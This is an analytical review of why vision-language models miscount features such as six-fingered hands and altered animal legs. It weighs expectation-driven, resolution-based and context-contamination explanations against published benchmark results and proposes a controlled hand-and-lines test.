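The strength of the evidence for six fingers is how many times likelier this picture would be if the hand had six fingers than if it had five. Suppose that, before anyone looks, five fingers are 999 times likelier than six. That is about the right order of magnitude for polydactyly. If the picture favours six by 100 to 1, the odds on five fall from 999 to 1 to 999/100, or about 10 to 1, and five is still the better answer. If the picture favours six by 10,000 to 1, the result is reversed:

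| The picture favours six by | Odds after looking | Chance of six |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | about 10 to 1 for five | 9% |
| 999 to 1 | even | 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 | about 10 to 1 for six | 91% |

So "five" is the reasonable answer whenever the evidence for six is weaker than 999 to 1. The evidence in a small, blurred photograph could easily be that weak, because the apparent sixth finger might be a shadow or part of another hand. At these odds, an observer who always said "five" without looking would be right about 99.9% of randomly chosen hands. Training on ordinary pictures therefore does little to teach a model to check the number of fingers.

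A five-fingered hand would almost never produce a sharp picture of six separate fingers, so for a person the evidence from such a picture would be far stronger than 10,000 to 1 and would easily overcome the expectation. The extra legs in VLMBias are also easy to see. An expectation of realistic strength could outweigh pictures like these only if something weakened the evidence between the pixels and the answer.

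The weakening could happen in the encoder, which might pass on only a vague impression of the fingers. It could also happen later, if the language model gives the image less weight than it should. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, provide a formula that includes such a weight. Their experiments set a picture against a written passage, but with no passage the formula reduces to:

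log-odds of six = log-odds before looking + *w* × log of the evidence from the image

In base-10 logarithms, the starting odds of 999 to 1 against six are about −3, and evidence of 10,000 to 1 for six is +4. If *w* is 1, the total is +1, or 10 to 1 for six. If *w* is 0.5, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, or 10 to 1 for five. Halving the weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the evidence to 100 to 1. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model sees the fingers poorly or sees them well but gives the image too little weight.

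### Do models really weigh evidence?

Barua and colleagues tested whether models behave in roughly this way. They used 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. In one, the passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. They measured how strongly four open models preferred each answer when given only the picture, only the passage or neither, and used these measurements to predict the models' preferences when given both. They also blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to make each source less reliable.

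The weighted formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that followed the more confident source did clearly worse. As the picture became blurrier, the models' preferences moved gradually towards the passage. These results suggest that models blend their sources, which fits a contest between expectation and image better than the idea that a model recognises the subject and never examines the rest.

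The study offers less support for the idea that models overvalue their expectations. In three of the four models, the preference measured without a picture or passage had about the weight it should have under Bayes' rule. In Qwen3.5-4B, it had only 53–66% of that weight. However, Barua and colleagues did not vary this preference independently, and they say that conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge still need to be tested.

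The formula is also difficult to apply to hands. In the experiments, the starting preference comes from the question alone. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't suggest a number until the model recognises a dog in the picture. The picture then supplies both the expectation of four legs and the evidence for five, whereas the formula treats its sources as independent.

A strong expectation is also not enough by itself to produce the error, because the models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested reliably named the new colours of recoloured objects. The image's evidence about number must either be weaker than its evidence about colour by the time the model uses it to answer, or be given less weight.

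### Repeated answers

If the right number is present but outweighed, it should sometimes appear when a model answers the same question many times. A model that chose answers in proportion to their probabilities, and gave "five" odds of 10 to 1 over "six", would still answer "six" about once in eleven tries. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested for this effect in three models, using the altered pictures in *CDH-Bench*. Sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15–22 percentage points and lowered the chance that every answer was the usual one by 14–18 points. The paper concludes that the models can access the visual evidence but their expectations suppress it.

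Random variation could produce much of the same gain. Suppose a model detects no sign of the sixth finger but outputs "six" in 3% of its answers. The chance of at least one "six" in eight answers is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, which is 19 percentage points higher than for a single answer. A fairer test would also sample eight answers for the matching five-fingered picture. If "six" appeared just as often there, the extra answers would not be evidence that the model had detected the sixth finger.

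Answers varied less in the tests by Vo and colleagues. They ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on VLMBias, and the most common answer to a question made up 92.79% of its answers on average. At least one of the five answers was correct for 26.55% of the questions, while the average accuracy of a single run was 17.89%.

### Being asked to count

One weakness of the Bayesian defence of "five" is that people don't ask about hands at random. Few people upload a picture of an ordinary hand and ask how many fingers it has. If people ask about one in 10,000 pictures of five-fingered hands and one in 100 pictures of six-fingered hands, the question itself favours six by 100 to 1. This lowers the starting odds on five from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A picture that favours six by 100 to 1 is now enough to make six the better answer, by about 10 to 1.

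These figures are invented, and the real ratio may be much smaller. Teachers and the makers of training sets ask many counting questions about ordinary things, so a model may have learned that the usual number is usually the right answer.

*CounterCount* warned the models that some images had been digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning meant that the usual odds didn't apply, so an observer with clear evidence of the extra part would have improved far more. Either the warning barely changed what the models expected, or the visual evidence behind their answers was too weak for the change to help much.

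### People also answer without looking

Another objection is that people do the same thing. For example, readers can overlook a repeated word because they don't expect it. Vo and colleagues tested this by showing each of 78 people pictures of five ordinary and five altered animals and asking how many legs each animal had. Each picture appeared for 0.2 to 2 seconds, depending on the group, and participants had no time limit for answering.

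| | Right, altered | Usual number, altered | Right, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% | 93.33% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% | 98.75% |
| People, 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% | 97.86% |
| People, 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% | 100.00% |
| Five models of spring 2025 | 2.12% | 94.14% | 100.00% |

The human range in the paper's conclusion, about 45% to 96%, doesn't match these detailed results. The upper figure is close to the 96.88% that people scored after two seconds on ordinary and altered animals combined.

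The objection is partly right. When people saw a picture for only 0.2 seconds, they did far better on ordinary animals than on altered ones, and in about two thirds of their errors on the altered ones they gave the usual number. So people also relied on expectation at first. But a longer look corrected most of these errors, whereas the models had the whole picture available and still gave the usual number 94% of the time. Even the people with the shortest viewing time, who could not have looked at the legs one by one, were right half the time.

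The comparison favours people in some ways. They chose from a list of answers, while the models had to supply a number. They also saw several altered animals in one session, so after the first few they had good reason to expect more, which a model that receives each question separately does not. *CounterCount* reports even higher human scores, 97.5% on altered pictures, but each of those answers is the majority vote of 25 people. If each person were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

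## The view that the model does not resolve the detail

People who saw an altered animal for only a fifth of a second often gave the usual number of legs, presumably because they had not had time to see the legs clearly. The second explanation for the six-fingered hand is that a vision-language model is always in a similar position. On this view, its visual tokens encode a hand but not how many fingers it has, and the prior expectation of five supplies the answer only because that detail is already missing.

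### How much of the image a finger gets

One version of this view concerns spatial resolution. Gemma 3 4B, the model in which Yang and colleagues traced a six-finger error, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. The number of tokens that cover a finger depends on how much of the image the hand fills. Suppose that six fingers stand side by side, each three times as wide as the gap beside it and five times as long as it is wide. If the hand fills half the image's width, or 448 pixels, each finger and its gap together span about 75 pixels.

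| Width of the hand | Width of a finger | Width of a gap | Area of a finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 112 pixels (2 tokens) | 37 pixels (0.67 of a token) | 20 tokens |
| Half the image | 56 pixels (1 token) | 19 pixels (0.33 of a token) | 5 tokens |
| A quarter of the image | 28 pixels (half a token) | 9 pixels (0.17 of a token) | 1.25 tokens |

Even when the hand fills the whole image, no gap between fingers is as wide as the area one token covers. When the hand fills a quarter of the image's width, as is common in ordinary photographs of people, a single token can cover most of two neighbouring fingers, and the gap between them is narrower than one of the original 14-pixel patches. Fingers held together would leave no gap.

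The arithmetic doesn't prove that the sixth finger is lost. Each visual token is a vector of 2,560 numbers, which is plenty to record that a square contains two fingertips with a gap between them. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the model averages them. Whether the encoder uses this capacity to track gaps depends on what its training rewarded. If a model miscounts a hand that fills the image, with about 20 tokens for each finger, a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

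### Shapes with no usual number

A better test is to ask about things for which the model has no expected answer. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues did this in *Vision language models are blind* (2024) with BlindTest, seven simple tasks using lines, circles, squares and other plain figures. The four mid-2024 models they tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 58.57% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing.

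Many of the errors looked like those of someone with blurred vision. When the models counted how many times two lines crossed (never, once or twice), they were right 57% of the time, and they did worse when the lines ran close together. They could usually tell whether two circles touched or overlapped, but not when the gap was small. When a red oval surrounded one letter of a word, they could read the word but often named the letter next to the circled one instead.

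Other results are harder to attribute to blur. GPT-4o sometimes said that two circles touched when the gap between them was half a circle's diameter, which is more than 80 pixels in the largest images. The models gave the right number of rows and columns for 34% of empty grids, but for 60% of grids with a word in every cell. The words make each cell different from its neighbours without making it bigger, which may make the rows and columns easier to keep apart.

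These scores are now out of date. Even among the models tested, the average rose from 46% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later.

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, asked 13 models to name regular polygons and count their sides. They used 2,000 images of shapes with three to eight sides, in varying colours, sizes and rotations. Without an image, all 13 models could say how many sides a named polygon has. With an image, they did well on triangles and squares and very badly on heptagons, which have seven sides. These are the side-counting scores of five of the models:

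| Model | Triangle | Square | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 58% | 71% |
| Molmo-7B | 100% | 100% | 7% | 94% | 51% | 94% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 100% | 100% | 72% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The researchers trace much of this to the image encoder. For each picture, they found the 20 others with the most similar encoder vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.1% of a triangle's neighbours were also triangles, but only 41.1% of a heptagon's were heptagons, and most of the rest were hexagons or octagons. With six kinds of shape, 41.1% is well above chance, so the encoder's output contains some information about the seventh side. Similarity between whole vectors is a crude measure, because the language model might use a small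 part of the vector that differs reliably between shapes.

A shortage of pixels can't be the reason. Every shape filled at least 15% of a 400 by 400 pixel image, so even the smallest heptagon had sides about 80 pixels long. Scaled to Gemma 3's input size, those sides are about 180 pixels long and span more than three tokens. If these encoders fail to resolve a heptagon, it is because they don't represent the number of sides well.

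The octagon results also count against this account. An octagon has more sides than a heptagon, and shorter ones for its size, yet Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision almost always got it right. Rudman and colleagues found that the polygons the models did poorly on are also the ones that books mention least, and that models shown a heptagon tended to answer six or eight. The models seem to have matched even a plain polygon to a familiar shape and given that shape's number of sides.

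Less familiar figures avoid this difficulty. The researchers joined pairs of polygons along a shared side, so that a triangle and a square made a five-sided figure. Most models scored zero on most of these, often because they gave the same number for every figure. GPT-4o correctly counted the sides of an arrow 89% of the time and those of a plus sign 88%, but every model scored zero when an arrow was placed on top of a plus sign.

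Another experiment suggests that the encoder is not the only weak point. The researchers wrote a random letter beside each side of a heptagon, and GPT-4o still counted the sides correctly only 7% of the time. When the prompt also told it to work through the letters, it was right 93% of the time. The visual tokens must have encoded the seven letters in both cases, but the model made little use of them when it answered directly. The tokens might not have kept seven unlabelled sides distinct, though, because a letter is much easier to recognise than a straight edge.

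### Counting up to 20

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (October 2025), Guo, Huang and colleagues removed the overlaps as well. They scattered triangles, squares and circles over a white image of 640 by 480 pixels, all the same size and none touching. Each image had one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each kind, and each of these three levels had 200 questions.

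They measured how often the models gave the exact number, and also how far off they were:

relative error = |answer − true number| ÷ true number

An answer of 8 for 16 circles, for example, has a relative error of 0.5. The table gives the average over all answers, including the correct ones, which count as zero.

| Model (2025) | Exact, one kind | Exact, two kinds | Exact, three kinds | Relative error, one kind | Relative error, three kinds |
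|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| GLM 4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52% | 43% | 38% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 33% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Kimi VL A3B | 29% | 22% | 19% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

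The best model Guo and colleagues tested was wrong 40% of the time when images had only one kind of shape, so their results don't support their conclusion that models count reliably in that case. Their conclusion that models fail when there are several kinds is also uncertain. An image with three kinds has about three times as many shapes on average as an image with one, so the lower scores may come from crowding.

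The relative errors are more informative. Qwen 2.5 72B had an average relative error of 0.04 with one kind of shape and was wrong 40% of the time, so its wrong answers missed by about 10% (0.04 ÷ 0.40), or one or two shapes out of 15. The model therefore estimates the number quite well without counting exactly, and it does so on separate shapes, where nothing suggests a particular number. An error of that size would be enough to turn six fingers into five or seven.

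Seven of the eight models were less accurate when told to count the shapes in the left half of the image, then those in the right half, and add the two counts. This may be only weak evidence about their vision, because the instruction came with a request for a short answer in a fixed format, which left no room to write down the count for each half, and some shapes would have straddled the middle.

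### How current models do

Models have improved a great deal since then. On the *Object Counting Benchmark*, which the software company Roboflow created and updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% at a low reasoning setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. The published scores are consistent with a test of only 74 questions. If the test is that small, the half-point gap between Fable and Neon is less than one question.

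The best evidence on the remaining errors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variations on each one to make families of four related questions.

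The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% under a stricter rule, which gave credit for a family of four questions only if the model answered all four correctly on all four tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%.

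The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would produce. If a model had a separate 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). So the errors must be concentrated in certain families. This would happen if the models consistently failed to resolve certain kinds of detail, but it would also happen with any set of questions that included a few hard families.

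Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that miscounted objects made up 23% of all wrong answers, and misjudged positions, directions or paths another 31%. Extra reasoning also helped much less on these questions than on text. That makes sense if the visual tokens don't contain the necessary detail, because reasoning can't recover it.

However, "visual perception" here describes the kind of question, not the cause of the error. A question about a six-fingered hand would go in this category even if the model had encoded all six fingers and answered "five" because of its prior. A model that starts from "hands have five fingers" can also reason at length and still not reach six. The 73% shows where current models' errors occur, but it is only weak evidence of their cause.

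### Which way the errors fall

If poor resolution were the whole explanation, miscounts should fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose that a model's estimate is the true number plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the model rounds the result to a whole number. These are its answers to the two kinds of hand:

| Answer | Six-fingered hand | Five-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|
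| 4 | 2% | 22% |
| 5 | 22% | 52% |
| 6 | 52% | 22% |
| 7 | 22% | 2% |

This model answers "seven" to a six-fingered hand as often as "five", and it is no better at ordinary hands than at unusual ones.

When models count plain shapes, some of their wrong answers are too high and others too low. In the sample answers on the project page of *Vision language models are blind* (2024), GPT-4o gave 7 for six overlapping circles and 11 for nine, while Claude 3 Sonnet gave 3 for five circles and 10 for nine. The relative errors in the study of counting up to 20 can't settle the matter, because they don't show whether an answer was too high or too low.

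The prediction fails for familiar things. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested made no counting errors on unaltered pictures, and when they miscounted the legs of altered animals, they nearly always gave the usual number. The matched pairs in *CDH-Bench* show a similar asymmetry in newer models such as gpt-5.4. Random errors alone can't explain why a model that counts four legs almost perfectly would nearly always miscount five.

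### Larger images

The view also predicts that more pixels will help. Vo and colleagues showed every picture in VLMBias at three sizes, 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels along the longer side, and found that size had only a marginal effect on accuracy. A bird's leg that takes up 2% of that side would be about 8 pixels across at the smallest size and 23 at the largest. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues likewise found little effect of image size in BlindTest, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got better at counting overlapping shapes as the images grew.

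These results count against the idea that the models just needed more pixels, but they are a weaker test than they seem. Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, so small and large copies of the same picture both become 256 tokens, and the leg gets the same share of them. A closed model that resizes images similarly would also gain little from a larger copy. On this view, accuracy should depend on how much of the picture the detail fills.

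Some results in VLMBias fit this view. The models scored 0.44% on car logos, which are often small in the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. They counted the stars on flags correctly 11.79% of the time and the stripes, which lie directly against each other, 4.52% of the time. They did slightly worse with the thin legs of birds (1.01%) than with the legs of mammals (2.50%).

None of these comparisons varies size alone. The car and shoe logos belong to different brands, some of which the models may know better than others, and stars differ from stripes in more than their spacing. The leg comparison also includes very few right answers, about 7 out of 690 for birds and 51 out of 2,040 for mammals. Thicker legs hardly helped, which suggests that thin legs were not the main problem.

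### What a prior does with weak evidence

Supporters of this view have a good explanation for the clustering of errors. They can accept that the model has a prior and argue that it decides the answer because the evidence from the image is weak. If the visual tokens support "five, six or seven" about equally, even a realistic expectation of five will determine the answer, as in the Bayesian calculation with weak evidence. The same mechanism explains the perfect scores on ordinary pictures, where the expected number is correct.

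BlindTest happens to include a comparison that shows this at work. The images of overlapping shapes had five to nine circles or pentagons in two rows, an arrangement like the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on both. Its accuracy was 19.37% on pentagons and 20.83% on circles, about what guessing would give. (The paper's summary table has 87.08% for circles, but that doesn't fit its own finding that Gemini was almost never right about more than five.)

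The wrong answers were quite different for the two shapes, though. When there were more than five shapes, Gemini answered "five" for 82.29% of the images with circles and for none of those with pentagons. It couldn't count either shape in this arrangement, but it usually answered "five" for the circles because only they resemble the Olympic rings. Claude 3 Sonnet showed a smaller difference, answering "five" for 49.73% of the images with circles and 22.39% of those with pentagons.

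So errors that cluster on the usual number are not evidence that the model resolved the detail. The view can still be held, but it now predicts the same answers as the view that expectation outweighs the image.

The reply is also incomplete without an explanation of why the evidence would be so weak when the detail is large and clear, like the extra legs in VLMBias, which were easy for people to see. One possible explanation, based on the polygon results, is that an encoder can represent a large shape well enough for it to be recognised and still represent its number of parts poorly. But the encoders can't be discarding everything about the alteration. In the yes/no check by Vo and colleagues, the models rejected some of the altered pictures but none of the originals, which would be impossible if the two kinds of picture produced the same visual tokens.

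Yang and colleagues found similarly mixed evidence inside Gemma 3. In the six-finger error they traced, the internal features that represent "6" were barely more active than those for unrelated numbers, although the model has other circuits that can count things in an image. A poorly resolved finger would produce this weak activity. But the researchers think that stronger signals for "hand" and "five" suppressed the "6" features. If they are right, part of the evidence for six was lost in the language model rather than in the encoder.

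## The view that recognised content elsewhere shifts the count

Yang and colleagues suspect that signals for "hand" and "five" can suppress "six" when a model answers a question about fingers. If so, those signals might also affect its answer about something else in the picture. Suppose an image shows a hand beside six separate black lines, and the model is asked only how many lines there are. The lines have no usual number, but on the third explanation the model may still answer "five" because the hand is there.

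Such a shift would be contamination, meaning that recognised content changes the count even though it has no bearing on the answer. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog is not an example, because the question is about the dog. The shift must also come from recognising the content. If a loaf of bread beside the lines disturbs the count as much as a hand does, the cause is clutter rather than recognition of the hand.

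### The hand-and-lines case

A recognised hand could shift the count of lines elsewhere in the image because the visual tokens don't depend on the question. Any link between the hand's tokens and "five" is present even when the user asks about lines, so later layers have to pick out the number that belongs to the lines.

If some of the hand's support for "five" reaches the line count, its effect will depend on how clear the lines are. If the lines favour six over five by 2 to 1 and the hand triples the odds on five, five leads by 3 to 2. If the lines favour six by 100 to 1, the same hand leaves six ahead by about 33 to 1. Contamination should therefore be easiest to find where the count is already uncertain.

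No controlled test or first-hand report of the hand-and-lines case appears to exist. The August 2026 trials in AGI Friday included only questions about fingers. For now the case is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments on other things.

### Tally marks in a patterned grid

One part of VLMBias involves counting lines. Vo and colleagues drew grids of between 6 by 6 and 12 by 12 cells, with dots or tally marks in every cell. The number of marks in a cell rises with its distance from the nearest edge, from one in the outer cells to as many as six in the middle. In one cell of each grid, the researchers broke the pattern by adding or removing a tally mark, removing a dot, or replacing a dot with another shape. They then asked about that cell, for example "How many lines are there in cell C3?"

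The five models from spring 2025 were right 22.44% of the time across both kinds of grid, and 56.02% of their wrong answers gave the number that fit the pattern. GPT-5, which came out later, scored 18.15%. The models can't have remembered the pattern, because the researchers invented it. The neighbouring cells also have no bearing on how many marks are in C3, so an unrelated feature seems to be affecting the count.

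The evidence is weaker than it seems because the odd cell always differs from the pattern by exactly one. A model that misjudged the cell by one, up or down at random, would give the pattern's number in about half of its errors. The observed 56% is not much higher, and for Claude Sonnet 3.7 the share was only 45%. A model might also give the pattern's number because it read the wrong cell. In a 6 by 6 grid, the pattern puts three marks in C3 and in two of the four cells that touch its sides. Where a square has replaced a dot, a model that counts all the shapes instead of only the circles will also give the pattern's number.

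Putting the same cell in a grid of random numbers would show how much the pattern matters. Even a clear effect would differ from the hand-and-lines case, because the suggested number comes from the regularity of the surrounding cells, while with a hand it would have to come from the model recognising a familiar object.

### Lines in familiar illusions

The optical illusions in VLMBias involve familiar content. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Vo and colleagues made versions in which the lines differ in length, and asked models, "Are the two horizontal lines equal in length?" They altered five other illusions in similar ways. The right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered version.

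Accuracy on the altered versions averaged 23.74%. According to the paper's text, 78.02% of the answers to them were the familiar but wrong answer, but in its detailed results this figure is the accuracy on the originals. Since the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", 76.26% of the answers to the altered versions must have been wrong.

| Model (spring 2025) | "Yes" to originals (right) | "Yes" to altered versions (wrong) |
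|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 95% |
| o3 | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 88% |
| Average | 78% | 76% |

The models answered "yes" almost as often when the lines differed as when they didn't. This would happen if they recognised the illusion and gave its well-known answer. In that case, the arrowheads affected the answer even though they have no bearing on the lengths of the lines. But a model that couldn't detect the difference and tended to answer "yes" would produce the same results. Asking about the same lines without arrowheads would distinguish between these explanations.

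Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found a similar error with pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as circles that look different in size and really are. Many models of the time took these pictures for illusions, apparently because of the resemblance alone.

These results concern length, size and shape, not number. Many texts also state that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, so a model could have learned that answer, but it could not have learned the number of lines beside a hand in this way. The illusions suggest that recognising a familiar figure can determine a model's answer about the figure's own lines. That is a weaker claim than that recognising a hand can change the model's count of separate lines beside it.

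### Taking the surroundings away

If surroundings cause errors, removing them should help. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures and asked the same counting questions again. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Five models of spring 2025 | Right | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the background | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |
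| Without the background | 38.14% | 35.12% | 26.74% |

Without the background, the models gave the usual answer much less often, but only about half of the answers that changed became right. The rest became other errors, so the models stopped recalling the usual number more often than they started counting correctly.

The experiment used "background" to mean different things for different types of image. For animals, the researchers cropped the pictures to the legs, which removed most of the animal. For flags, they redrew the design so that it looked substantially different. Both changes removed the subject of the question or the features that made it recognisable, so the experiment doesn't test contamination. The improvement supports the view that recognising a dog produces the answer "four", but it doesn't show that an unrelated object can do so. Cropping also makes the legs a larger part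 of the picture, which would help a model that had trouble resolving them.

*CounterCount* avoids the change in size by leaving the counted parts in place and blurring everything else. This raised average accuracy on altered pictures by only 4.3 percentage points across 16 models and lowered the bias rate by 4.8 points. The gain may be smaller because some subjects were still recognisable from their unblurred parts, such as a bird from its legs or feathers. The models were also newer and chose from four options, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

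Context also affects what models call an object. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, showed six open models photographs and asked them to name the object at given coordinates. In some photographs, the researchers had replaced the original object, such as a laptop on an office desk, with another of similar real-world size that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, 50% of the replacements that fitted well, and 40% of those that fitted moderately or badly.

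Replacing a laptop with another laptop did not lower accuracy, so the editing did not cause the drop. But accuracy was about 30 points lower than for the originals even when the new object belonged in the scene, so the mismatch between object and scene accounts for only about 10 points of it.

The researchers also got better evidence by covering parts of the photographs with visual noise. The more noise they added to the surroundings, the better the models named objects that didn't belong there. When they put a moderate amount of noise on the object instead, the models still named half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. The models were evidently relying on the scene to guess what the object was.

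Using the scene to name an object is usually sensible, because an office makes a laptop more likely than a ham. The scene therefore has some bearing on the answer, whereas a hand has none on the number of lines. *COOCo* shows that recognised surroundings can change an answer about one part of a picture, but it tests naming, not counting.

### Words that compete with the picture

Recognised content can also be text. Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name in a strip above each picture, such as "Adidas" over a shoe with four stripes. Average accuracy fell by 4.49 points. The drop ranged from 2.67 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.56 for o4-mini, and was larger for the three thinking models than for the other two.

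The name doesn't indicate how many stripes are in the picture, but it identifies what the question is about, so it reinforces an expectation that the picture already creates. A test of contamination would put "Adidas" above an unrelated picture, such as a five-legged dog. The experiment also doesn't compare the name with a neutral word, so some of the loss could come from the strip itself, which leaves less room for the picture if the model resizes the image to a fixed size.

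The labels on a chart can have a much larger effect. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, a study for the software company Posit, Altman and Couch (2026) tested three models. When the data had generic names such as "x" and "y", GPT-5.2 described the pattern correctly in 100% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Altman and Couch then secretly altered a well-known set of diamond prices so that larger diamonds cost less. None of the models ever reported the downward slope.

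A second copy of the same model, instructed to ignore the labels, described such charts fairly accurately, so the chart was not too hard to read. When the first copy received that description, it usually expressed doubt about it or did not use it. As with the Adidas title, though, the labels identify the subject of the question. The study shows how strongly an expectation about diamonds can affect an answer about diamonds, but not that it can affect an answer about something else.

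The Stroop task comes closer to separating the two. In this standard psychology test, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. According to *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025), they respond more slowly and make more errors when the word and ink conflict. The word's meaning has no bearing on the ink's colour, so the interference fits the definition of contamination.

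In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the task on CLIP, an image encoder that can also score how well a caption fits a picture. They made 90 pictures of colour words in conflicting colours and had CLIP choose among ten captions that each named an ink. It chose the right one only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into non-words, keeping the font, size, position and ink the same, it chose the right one about 78% of the time. The scrambled pictures were just as cluttered, so clutter can't explain the errors with real words.

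Results for complete vision-language models are less consistent. Teker and colleagues asked six open models, "What color is the word in this image?" When the ink colour conflicted with the word, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, while LLaVA named it 54.4% of the time. The question is ambiguous, since a model that answers "blue" could be referring to the word's meaning. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL-7B specifically about the ink, it was right 60.0% of the time, but only 31.1% of the time when a longer prompt told it to ignore the word. Mentioning the word may have strengthened its influence. Over a wider range of prompts, accuracy varied from 24% to 97%.

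These are mostly older models, and a larger comparison found a weaker preference for text. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), 37 of 43 models were about as good at naming the colour as at reading the word, and only four strongly favoured the word. Accuracy still fell overall when the word and colour disagreed, so a model can do worse on conflicts without favouring either one. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) argues that the better scores overstate progress, because models still fail when the question is written inside the image.

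The Stroop results are the clearest evidence that recognised content can change an answer about a different feature. However, the word and the ink are features of the same object, and both suggest a colour as the answer. The word "red" also names a colour directly, while a hand only implies the number five.

### Features attached to the wrong object

A model can also register all the features in an image but attach one to the wrong object. The difficulty of matching each feature to its object is called the binding problem. In a picture of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, some objects share a colour or a shape, so a model that loses track of which colour belongs to which shape might report a yellow X.

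*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) used the number of such overlapping trios in a picture to measure how easily its objects could be confused. Models describe scenes less accurately as that number rises, according to a summary in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026). *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that objects sharing one feature had partly similar internal vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it attributes the errors to interference between these vectors. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) notes that binding failures can make a model leave objects out of a count or count them twice.

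In the hand-and-lines case, the misplaced feature would be the number, with the model attaching the fingers' "five" to the lines. This goes beyond the evidence, since colours and shapes are features of single objects and a number is a feature of a group. An experiment could test the idea by varying how closely the lines resemble fingers in colour, thickness and direction. If binding is the problem, the error should be more common when the resemblance is close. The resemblance should matter much less if recognising a hand raises the chance of "five" in general.

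### A test of the hand-and-lines case

A direct test could use plain pictures with four to eight black lines, all separate and of equal length. Each arrangement of lines would appear once beside an open hand, once beside a neutral object, and once alone. The neutral object, such as a loaf of bread, should be about as large and detailed as the hand but have no usual number of parts. The model would receive each picture in a new conversation, always with the question "How many black lines are there?"

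Everything else has to stay the same, because small changes can affect counting. Sengupta, Moradinasab and Liu (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, built artificial pictures to study how accuracy varies with properties of the image and the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that giving shapes random colours made GPT-4o and GLM 4.5V more accurate but disrupted some other models.

The measure of contamination is how much the hand increases the share of "five" answers when five is wrong:

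contamination index = share of "five" beside a hand − share of "five" beside the neutral object

The shares are averages over the pictures with four, six, seven and eight lines. The index excludes pictures with five lines because "five" is correct there, and a model could give that answer more often just by counting better. Those pictures are still a useful check, since contamination should raise accuracy on them.

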